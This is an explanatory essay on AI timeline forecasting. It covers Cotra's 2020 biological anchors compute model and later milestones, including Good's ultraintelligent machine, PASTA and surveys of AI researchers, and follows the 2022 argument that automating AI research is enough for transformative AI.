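# Compute Forecasts and the Shift from Transformative AI to Automated AI Research

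## How the 2020 biological anchors report turned compute into a date

A compute forecast of artificial intelligence estimates how much computing it takes to train an AI system of a stated ability, and in which year somebody will be able to afford that much. The approach fits the way developers build current systems. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, run it over one example after another, and adjust the parameters a little each time. All of this is arithmetic, so one unit covers it: the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. AlphaStar, the laboratory DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, took roughly 1e23 FLOP to train. (1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros; each further zero is one "order of magnitude".)

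The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft of more than 200 pages. Cotra wrote it as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether AI could plausibly transform the world within ten to twenty years, because the answer would change what it funded. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had put the chance of this happening within twenty years at 10% or more, which is why the year 2036 often comes up in these discussions. In 2022 Cotra revised her forecast and lowered its target to an AI that can automate AI research.

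In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others made similar forecasts by estimating the computing power of the human brain and asking when a computer that powerful would be cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates too early because they accounted only for the cost of running a brain-like program, not the vastly higher cost of finding one, which in machine learning means training it.

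### The target: a virtual remote worker

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra tied this to economic growth, with TAI making the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of about 25. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she said Open Philanthropy had deliberately left open what the software looks like, to avoid arguments over whether it has feelings or is a single program.

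To make the question concrete enough to calculate, Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have a transformative effect if many copies of it were widely deployed. Transformative AI could arrive before that date, for instance through a collection of specialised models, or after it, if suitable data and training environments lag behind the hardware.

Cotra pictured a transformative model as able to do nearly everything a remote human worker can do, especially scientific research. She thought a "virtual human", about as good, fast and cheap as a person working through a computer, was clearly sufficient and not far above what was necessary. Such a model could raise growth by taking over a wide range of jobs directly, or by speeding up research on other powerful technologies by much more than ten times. For the research route, she imagined an automated scientist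 or engineer that does the hardest parts of the work, including picking up new ideas quickly, with human researchers too slow to help much.

### From a brain to a training requirement

The training requirement is the number of FLOP it takes to train an AI of a stated ability with the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra fixed the year at 2020 and used this formula for her central cases:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

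F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much material as a person would in one second (for text, three or four words). P is the number of parameters. The bracket gives the number of training examples, which grows with P at a rate researchers had measured on language models; K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run for each training example.

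Cotra based F on an estimate of the brain's computation. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses fire about once a second and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives around 1e15 FLOP per second. Cotra lowered this by a factor of ten because a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person, then raised it by a factor of about a hundred because human designs tend to fall short of natural ones, as she illustrated by comparing cameras with eyes. This gave 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. From the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks, she then estimated about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

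The target matters because it is natural to compare an AI with a whole human brain if it has to stand in for almost any remote worker, but not if it only has to answer customer calls.

H, the time a model acts before it gets feedback on how well it did, is harder to pin down. A language model gets feedback as soon as it predicts a word. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. A student can spend an hour on a mathematics problem before checking the answer, and an animal lives for years before natural selection acts on whether it has reproduced. Because everything else is multiplied by H, raising it from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

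One of Cotra's examples applies the formula to a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She supposes that a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain is enough, with 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters. A person needs about an hour to learn a game, so H is 3,600 seconds. The formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model, because she thought the result would not have been worth the money.

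Cotra chose a learning task because her automated scientist has to master fields that its training data do not cover, and existing training methods learn very slowly. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, compared with a few years for a human professional, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, read for the equivalent of 3,000 years. Cotra doubted that researchers would write a much more efficient learning procedure by hand. She thought they would more likely have to train the model to learn, a technique called meta-learning, in which each example is a complete episode of acquiring some difficult skill. Evolution presumably gave humans this ability over generations that lasted months or years, which, taken at face value, puts the horizon at months or years too.

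The same picture of the target therefore pushed up both model size and horizon length. Cotra did see ways around the need for long horizons. She thought models trained on short horizons could already take over more than 5% of paid work, including customer service, routine coding and looking up papers. People can reward a step that looks promising without waiting for the final outcome, and long reasoning may break up into short pieces. OpenAI's program for the game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes and beat strong players in games that last about twenty minutes. She expected such tricks to work better by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

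Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and a small model of hers shows why. In the model, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, with skills ranging from one second to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The compute requirement differs by a factor of about 150,000 between these cases, and no one had any evidence on q. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* later tentatively concluded that horizon lengths are too hard to measure for estimates of this kind.

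### Six anchors, thirteen orders of magnitude

Cotra responded to the uncertainty by spreading her bets over six "biological anchors", each a different guess at what the requirement resembles. Three are the brain-sized network with a short, medium or long horizon. The other three approach the question from biology in other ways:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 1e24 FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upwards by several orders of magnitude, because machine learning systems have always needed far more experience than people to learn the same task.
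- **Evolution.** This counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, with about 1e21 creatures alive at any time and a nematode worm standing in for the average ancestor.
- **Genome.** The model runs at brain scale but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and horizons of one to 32 years. Nobody builds networks like that, and by the same reasoning a model that learns video games would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, yet none existed.

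The table gives Cotra's median requirement for each anchor and the weight she gave it, as set out in *grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The last two columns show her assumptions about improvements in algorithms.

| Anchor | Median requirement, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Median requirement by 2100 (FLOP) |
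|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 1e26 |
| Short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 1e31 | 15% | 3 years | 3e29 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | 3e31 |
| Long horizon (about 1 year) | 1e38 | 20% | 2 years | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | 1e36 |

The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and the full distribution spans about 22. The weights add up to 90%, and Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Without the evolution anchor, the weights add up to 80%, the chance she gave that the methods of 2020 would suffice for transformative AI if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount.

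She also reduced the probability of low compute requirements. If training a transformative model had cost only $1 million in 2020, somebody would probably have done it already, so she gave very low probability to requirements of that size and reduced the penalty gradually up to a cost of about $30 billion. People who expected TAI within five years objected that this nearly ruled out their view in advance, and Cotra conceded to Filan that it partly did.

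Choosing the weights for the six anchors is the most subjective step in the report, and most of the criticism Cotra received was about it. Equal weights gave her a similar median but quite different odds of transformative AI within the next five or ten years.

### Three trends that close the gap

With a requirement in hand, the date depends on how fast three other quantities move.

**Algorithms.** Better methods reach the same result with fewer FLOP. Cotra's main evidence was an OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with halvings every 2 to 3.5 years, because image classification is a narrow benchmark that many groups work on directly, whereas nobody can tune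 their methods on a transformative model that does not exist yet. She also capped the total gain at two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and it turned out to be her least accurate.

Cotra estimated that 2020 hardware provided 1e17 FLOP per dollar and assumed this would double about every 2.5 years, slightly slower than Moore's law. Hardware prices had improved by twelve orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and she allowed for six more by the end of the century.

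The report projected that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025. Spending would then double every two years, according to Epoch AI's summary, or every two and a half, according to Cotra's interview with Filan, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In 2021, 1% of US GDP was about $233 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. Some readers found this ceiling absurdly high, and others thought it far below what transformative AI would be worth to a buyer.

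Forecasters often combine the three trends into one number called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. With 2020 as the base year, TAI becomes affordable when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches the amount needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms.

### One anchor worked through

The calculation below uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight. This anchor requires 3e34 FLOP, and algorithmic progress halves that requirement every two years until it reaches 3e31 around 2040. The calculation assumes that the compute a dollar buys and total spending each double every 2.5 years. It simplifies Cotra's model by using a single number for the requirement instead of a wide distribution, and by stopping algorithmic progress abruptly instead of letting it level off gradually.

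| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP it buys | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 | 5e33 |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6e18 | 1e29 | 2e32 |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 1e20 | 2.6e31 | 3e31 |

The shortfall is about ten-million-fold in 2025 and under two-thousand-fold in 2035. It is nearly gone by 2045, so this anchor gives a date around then.

The same steps put the short-horizon anchor at about 2037 and the long-horizon anchor in the 2060s at the earliest. The evolution anchor is not reached this century, because even at the 2100 limit of 1e23 FLOP per dollar, a trillion-dollar run provides 1e35 FLOP, a tenth of the amount required by then.

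By the same sums, a tenfold cut in the compute requirement brings the date forward by about two and a half years while all three trends continue, and by about four years once algorithms stop improving. Any argument that TAI needs a smaller model or a shorter horizon therefore implies an earlier date, by roughly that much for each tenfold cut.

### The dates that came out

Cotra's full calculation repeats this for every value of the requirement and weighs the results. Her headline estimate was a median of about 2050, with a 15% chance of TAI by 2036. Epoch AI's table of the model's output gives a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

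Small changes to the inputs affect the probabilities for early years most. In an interview with Filan, Cotra raised the spreadsheet's starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion, and the chance of TAI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year raised the chance by 2036 from 20% to 25%. The 20% was the spreadsheet's starting value in that interview, higher than her headline estimate of 15%. She trusted the median more than either tail. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of TAI by early dates, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles would slow progress, and underestimated it by late dates, because researchers would by then have found other routes.

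The exact median in the output is 2052, but Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had, so later writers quote different years. Epoch AI lists 2052. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 2053, most likely from a slightly different reading of the same calculation.

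## Milestones proposed before 2022, and where AI research ranked among them

Cotra's median forecast of 2050 is for AI that transforms the economy. Other forecasters had chosen other milestones, and the choice could change a forecast by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about two milestones. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks people are now paid to do within 25 years, and a 50% chance that it could do 99% of them within 50 years.

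A milestone defined as a share of tasks makes no distinction between tasks. The argument for singling out AI research, which dates to the 1960s, is that a machine able to do it would also speed up the development of machines that do everything else.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) on talks about artificial intelligence that he gave in 1962 and 1963. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last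 invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, but Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires more than his argument needs. A machine that could design better machines would set off the explosion even if it could not write a decent poem or argue a legal case. Without those extra abilities, the milestone is close to automated AI research. The weak point in the argument is Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that designs a better machine once may find the next improvement harder, and the process speeds up only if the gain in ability outruns the growing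 difficulty.

### Karnofsky's automated science

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky chose a milestone between Good's and Cotra's. He called it PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", which refers to AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The systems have to cover chemistry, medicine and engineering as well as AI, but they do not have to drive trucks or run shops.

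Karnofsky took a feedback loop from an account of long-run economic growth. More people have more ideas, ideas produce more resources, and for most of history more resources meant more people. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more copies of an automated scientist.

If the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and the number of AI researchers rises in step with the economy, then growth speeds up with each doubling. An economy that starts out doubling every 25 years has twice as many researchers after its first doubling, so the second takes 12.5 years, the third about six, and all further doublings fit within 50 years of the start. Real growth would hit limits long before that, since ideas get harder to find and factories take time to build. But a few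 doublings would be enough to produce the tenfold faster growth by which Cotra defined transformative AI.

Good's feedback loop involves only machine design, whereas Karnofsky's involves the whole economy, including the factories that make the chips. Karnofsky's loop therefore needs AI with a wider range of abilities, and each cycle probably takes longer. But it depends less on whether better software can keep improving AI when hardware is fixed.

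His dates were a little later than Cotra's, with more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He drew on her report more than on any other forecast.

Readers disputed the target as well as the dates. One objected that "comparable to the industrial revolution" is too vague to check. The world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so computers may already qualify. The same reader thought defining the target by faster growth left out much of what people fear from AI, because software could come to control the future even if the economy grew by only 1% a year.

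### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, changed the milestone he was forecasting in 2020. Early that year he gave human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040, which his colleague Eli Lifland translates into a median of about 2050. In November he instead forecast the "point of no return," after which people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer make much difference, and gave it a 50% chance of coming by 2030.

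That date helps people decide what to work on and how soon. It may also come well before AI can match people at everything, for instance if governments already depend on systems they cannot control. Some of the 20-year drop should therefore come from the new target.

His later forecasts suggest that the change of target explains only a small part of the difference. In August 2021 his median for his "AI timelines", with no mention of a point of no return, was about 2029. If he meant human-level AI, his date for roughly the same target had fallen by about 21 years within 18 months, and the new target explains almost none of the difference. He may still have meant the point of no return. But by November 2023 his median for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely was 2027. That is a demanding bar, yet the date was earlier than the one he had given for the point of no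 return. Three years of new evidence separate those two forecasts, so the targets could still have been several years apart in 2020, but a gap of 20 years is hard to reconcile with the forecasts.

The starting point is also uncertain, because a 40% chance by 2040 could imply a median in the mid-2040s or well after 2050, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. Lifland gives 2050 only as a rough conversion to a median.

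His essay of 2021 points to a change of belief about compute. In it he asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 and twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, a trillion times as much. He sketched five possibilities:

- a much larger relative of AlphaStar
- a much larger relative of GPT-3
- a cheap version of evolution, run on computers
- detailed simulation for engineering
- a rough emulation of the brain

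Asking whether twelve orders of magnitude more compute would be enough for transformative AI separates how much compute it requires from when anyone could pay for it. AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP, so twelve orders of magnitude more is 1e35. Four of Cotra's anchors, which together hold more than half of the weight, have medians below that. A reader convinced by Kokotajlo's five possibilities will give a higher probability that 1e35 is enough, and the extra probability has to fall somewhere within the twelve orders of magnitude. If someone puts the total at 80% and spreads it evenly, the first six orders of magnitude get 40%. In the worked example for Cotra's model, the largest training run reaches 1e29 FLOP, six orders of magnitude above AlphaStar, in 2035. On these assumptions, the chance of transformative AI by 2035 is 40% before counting any progress in algorithms, compared with her headline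 figure of 15% by 2036.

None of this involves a lower target. Automated AI research did come up in the discussion under the essay, where one reader suggested that machine-discovered learning methods would eventually beat hand-designed ones, and that the upper limit to keep in mind was fully automated research. Kokotajlo's group later made AI research a milestone of its own. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" for 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

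### What AI researchers expected of their own job

AI researchers themselves gave much later dates. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Most of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group gave dates for the automation of four specific jobs, including AI researcher, and of all occupations.

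The combined forecast put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. Cotra noted in her 2020 report that the median date for automating the job of AI researcher was about 2104. These answers contradict each other, because AI research is a task that human workers do, so if machines can do every task by 2061, they can do AI research by then. The contradiction is clearest among respondents who had studied in Asia, who put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI researchers 109 years away. They expected all occupations to be automated in 104 years, five years before AI researchers.

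AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, has repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. It ran the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives that edition's main dates.

| Survey year | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated | Gap |
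|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI research is both a task and an occupation. The newest answer on HLMI therefore implies that machines will be able to do it by 2042, while the answer on occupations implies that it could take up to 56 years longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, pointed out that "every task" is a very high bar because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones. If so, machines should be able to do AI research well before HLMI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and quoting a range instead of a median, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

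Respondents put their own job so late partly because of how the question was worded. They gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks, and Grace and colleagues found that wording changed the answers to all their forecasting questions. A forecast about mathematics can be used as a rough check. A small group of respondents estimated when AI would routinely prove theorems fit for the top journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. Their median was 43 years, or about 2059, roughly half as long as others expected it to take for AI research as a job.

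Respondents expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers by about 2027, retail salespeople by 2031, surgeons by 2053 and AI researchers half a century after that. Wording cannot explain this order, because all four jobs came from the same set of questions. The order is close to how hard the jobs are for people to enter. Karnofsky warned against expecting AI to advance in that order, since computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell a dog from a cat. Researchers may also have judged their own job harder to automate because they know its difficulties better than those of surgery. But research may be among the hardest jobs to automate, because it deals with new problems and the results can take months to arrive. Cotra gave her automated scientist long training horizons for much the same reasons.

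Karnofsky attributed the inconsistent dates to respondents not having thought very hard. A third of them told Grace and colleagues that they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive, but 39% said they had thought about it a lot or a great deal, so his explanation accounts for at most part of the inconsistency.

Half of respondents also doubted the feedback loop, rating the argument for an intelligence explosion as unlikely to be broadly correct, while 29% rated it as likely. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. Someone with these views has little reason to treat AI research differently from other skilled jobs.

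The order in which machines learn jobs matters a great deal for Good's argument. If AI research is among the last, the loop starts when there is little left to automate, and a forecast of automated AI research gives a later date than a forecast of transformative AI. Only someone who thinks the surveyed researchers ranked their own job wrongly would consider automated AI research a lower bar than transformative AI.

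There are reasons to discount their ranking. The newest survey had a 10% response rate, and according to Portfolio it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. These researchers see the most of AI's use in AI research. The bias may also run the other way, since such surveys can over-represent people who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

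More recent studies have focused on AI research directly. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers expected AI to speed up their programming first, then handle parts of a project, and finally run whole research cycles. They were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result, but disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought AI capable of improving itself already existed, while another 21% expected it within two years. The sample is small, and the poll's definition covers a system that helps build its successor with little human involvement. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked about a more demanding milestone, machines that do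 the whole job better and more cheaply than a person.

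## August 2022: the argument that automating AI research is enough

In August 2022 Cotra published a two-year update on her forecast, moving her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The first reason she gave, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was that a less capable model could be transformative. Her 2020 report had assumed that a transformative model would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can do. She now thought it was enough for AI to do most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering, so long as this made AI progress many times faster. She credited discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others for leading her to this view.

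### The old chain and the new one

In 2020, Cotra described AI becoming transformative by automating science as a whole. This would in effect give the world far more scientists, and technology would advance explosively. Karnofsky's account of automated science is similar.

Her 2022 route starts one step earlier, with AI automating AI research. This sets off a feedback loop within AI development that produces much better AI, which can automate science along with much else. From there the route is the same as before. In effect, she put Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, before Karnofsky's.

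Cotra did not number her premises, but the argument needs four:

1. An AI that does most of the tasks in machine learning research and engineering would make AI progress many times faster.
2. Faster progress would soon produce much better AI, including AI that can automate science.
3. Automated science would set off explosive technological progress.
4. Automating AI research takes less training compute than automating science as a whole.

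The claims about speed, better AI and automated science imply that automating AI research is enough. The forecast date moves earlier only because of the further claim that an automated AI researcher needs less compute than an AI scientist. If both needed the same amount, they would become affordable in the same year.

The claim that automated science would transform the world is the same as in 2020. Someone who rejected the original forecast because they doubted this claim, perhaps thinking that factories and clinical trials take time however good the research is, has no reason to find the new version more convincing.

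The 2020 target would have its effect once people used copies of it everywhere, but an automated AI researcher could have its main effect inside one company that never sells it. The early steps of the new route therefore do not depend on how quickly other businesses adopt AI.

### Ten years of work in one

Cotra explained the new route with a simplified example in which human researchers are about ten years from working out how to train an AI scientist. If they immediately received AI developers that made the whole field ten times faster, they would need only about one year.

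With a constant speed-up, the wait is ten years divided by the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up saves nine years and a twofold one saves five, so the argument does not depend on a speed-up as large as tenfold.

A speed-up could also fade, for instance if the AI developers quickly used up the easy improvements, or it could grow, as Cotra expected, because better AI would be better at AI research. The table applies both possibilities to her example. In the rows where the speed-up fades, the speed above the ordinary human pace halves at a fixed interval.

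| Speed-up of AI progress | Years until an AI scientist |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 2 times, constant | 5 |
| 3 times, constant | 3.3 |
| 10 times, constant | 1 |
| 10 times at first, extra speed halves every year | 1.5 |
| 10 times at first, extra speed halves every six months | 3.6 |
| 10 times at first, extra speed halves every three months | 6.8 |
| 2 times at first, doubling after every two years' worth of progress | 1.9 |

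How long the speed-up lasts can matter more than its initial size. If a tenfold speed-up fades with a half-life of three months, the AI developers contribute a little over three years of extra progress, however long they keep working. A steady twofold speed-up leads to the AI scientist sooner than that. A speed-up that starts at twofold and keeps growing does nearly as well as a constant tenfold one.

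Her example also assumes that everything in the field speeds up together. Under the 2020 assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms improve 32-fold in ten years, while compute per dollar and spending each grow 16-fold, for a combined gain of about 8,000-fold. AI systems that write code and run experiments would mostly speed up algorithmic progress. If they made it ten times faster and the other two stayed on trend, the same combined gain would take about 2.2 years instead of one. It would take 5.7 years with a threefold speed-up and 7.2 years with a twofold one.

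Even the 2.2 years is a little optimistic by the standards of the 2020 model, because it requires algorithms to improve more than 2,000-fold and Cotra capped their total improvement for this anchor at 1,000-fold.

The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work AI takes over. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks instantly and people spend all their time on the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times faster. Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes the work ten times faster. Cotra's phrase "most of the tasks" could therefore mean a speed-up of anywhere from just over twofold to far more than tenfold. The calculation assumes that researchers' labour is what limits progress. One reader of the update doubted that because experiments also need scarce computing power, and later work has concentrated on this objection.

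### Why AI research should need less compute

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI research to be among the last jobs to be automated, but Cotra's forecast came to depend on nearly the opposite view. Her reasons fit the formula from her 2020 report, in which the training requirement depends on model size and effective horizon length.

Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so Cotra expected the model to be noticeably smaller. A smaller network does less arithmetic per subjective second and needs fewer training examples, so the formula makes the compute requirement proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of 1.8. A model one tenth the size would need about one sixtieth of the compute. By the 2020 model's rule of thumb, each tenfold cut in required compute brings the date forward by about two and a half years, so this reduction would bring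 it forward by four or five years.

The horizon can change the requirement by much more. In 2020 her median estimate of the horizon was several subjective hours, mainly because she expected a transformative model to need meta-learning on long tasks.

Her opinion of how hard it is to train efficient learning had hardly changed by 2022. She had seen little evidence that developers could do it more cheaply than she had assumed, or that ordinary training could match human efficiency without it. She considered two apparent counterexamples:

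- Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples, such as two English sentences with their French translations, and then continue it. Cotra thought this told her little, because a bilingual person would see the pattern immediately. The model already knows both languages, so the task has a short horizon.
- EfficientZero, a program that plays video games, needed only a couple of hours of play per game. But what it learned in that time was how the game behaves, for instance that the paddle moves left and right, and it then searched ahead for good moves. Cotra guessed that a person works this out in 15 to 60 seconds, which makes the program at least a hundred times slower.

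One reader found the comparison with EfficientZero unfair because adults have already spent years watching things move and collide. Cotra gave examples of what would have changed her mind, such as a model that trains on many video games and then learns to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours, or one that does well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

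She had changed her view of what the first transformative models have to do. If they mainly need to speed up AI development, they can rely on skills they practised heavily in training and may not need to learn new things efficiently. She gave reasons why AI development suits such a model.

AI companies could train coding models on the enormous amount of code that programmers have published, along with their own private code, recordings of what their engineers type, and exercises that slightly smaller coding models generate. Cotra also thought that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is in some sense visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that went into it.

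This is more convincing for programming than for research. Finished code shows how somebody implemented an idea, but usually not which ideas they tried before it or why they gave them up. Another gap, raised in the discussion of her post, is that the code for running very large training jobs is specialised and much of it is a commercial secret. A model therefore has fewer examples to learn from in an area that matters a lot for AI progress.

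Ideas in programming and machine learning can be checked quickly. A programmer can run a program and see at once whether it works. A machine learning researcher can change the design of a small network, train it, and compare its score with the old one. In biology, the equivalent check might take weeks in a laboratory. There are many changes to try in machine learning, including changes to the architecture (how the network's parts fit together), the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the rule for adjusting the parameters. An AI could make progress by trying many of them, even with modest judgement about which are promising.

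Fast checks directly shorten the effective horizon. Moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon anchor reduces the median requirement from 3e34 FLOP to 1e31 FLOP, a factor of 3,000.

An unreliable AI is also more useful when its work is easy to check. If it succeeds half the time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, and easy checks make it possible to pick out the successes. Recent experience with coding systems fits this. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts that AI will do far better on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check and need few new ideas. It measures performance by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes at a given success rate. This differs from the effective horizon in Cotra's formula.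 The post predicts that by the end of 2026 the time horizon on such tasks will be years to decades at a 50% success rate, but only hours or days at 90%.

This supports Cotra on the engineering half of the job but much less on the research half, since the forecast excludes tasks that depend on new ideas, such as choosing a good experiment. Some research results also take a lot of compute to check. A change that helps a small network may not help a very large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one.

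Cotra still expected AI eventually to learn wholly new skills much more efficiently than it did in 2022. But she now thought this would probably happen after coding models with short horizons, doing tasks similar to those they had seen in training, had already sped up AI research enormously.

### The GPT-N anchor

Once short horizons looked more plausible, Cotra took the shortest seriously as a separate case, which she called "GPT-N" after OpenAI's language models. Under this anchor, the training requirement is about the compute needed to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

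Cotra's 2020 short-horizon anchor spread the effective horizon evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one to about 1,000 subjective seconds, so the middle value was about 32 seconds. She put a plain language model such as GPT-3 at about one second, so the GPT-N anchor needs roughly 32 times less compute. The short-horizon median was 1e31 FLOP, which puts the GPT-N median at about 3e29 FLOP.

Under the 2020 assumptions about budgets and hardware, the simplified calculation used earlier for the medium-horizon anchor gives a date of about 2032 for a training run of this size. That is five years earlier than the date for the short-horizon anchor.

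She allowed that developers might train a model to predict text and then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Her argument assumes that reinforcement learning needs many orders of magnitude less data than the original training, so it adds little to the total compute. If it turned out to need nearly as much compute as the original training, the horizon would in effect be longer, and the compute requirement would move back towards her older anchors.

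She had thought of this possibility in 2020, but it seemed less important then. A model that only continues text one word at a time is poorly suited to replacing every remote worker but better suited to writing and testing code, so the anchor gets its weight from the lower target of automating AI research.

Readers questioned Cotra's assumptions about training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022, in their work on the Chinchilla language model, that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra's formula used the slower growth suggested by earlier research, and she concluded that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. One reader objected that nobody has to follow the new recipe, so a better recipe can only reduce the compute needed for training. Cotra was right about a model of fixed size, which now takes more compute to train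 properly, while the reader was right that a given level of ability takes less, because a smaller model trained on more data can reach it. The disagreement therefore depends on whether brain size is a good guide to model size, which all the brain-based anchors assume.

The other difficulty is that there may not be enough text. One reader compared the 22 trillion data points that the 2020 report gave for a median transformative model with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) That is a sevenfold shortfall, and the Chinchilla result makes it larger. Audio, video and private text could fill some of the gap. Another reader expected researchers to find ways to use data more efficiently, because data had not limited them before the Chinchilla result and they now had a reason to look.

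### From automated research to transformative AI

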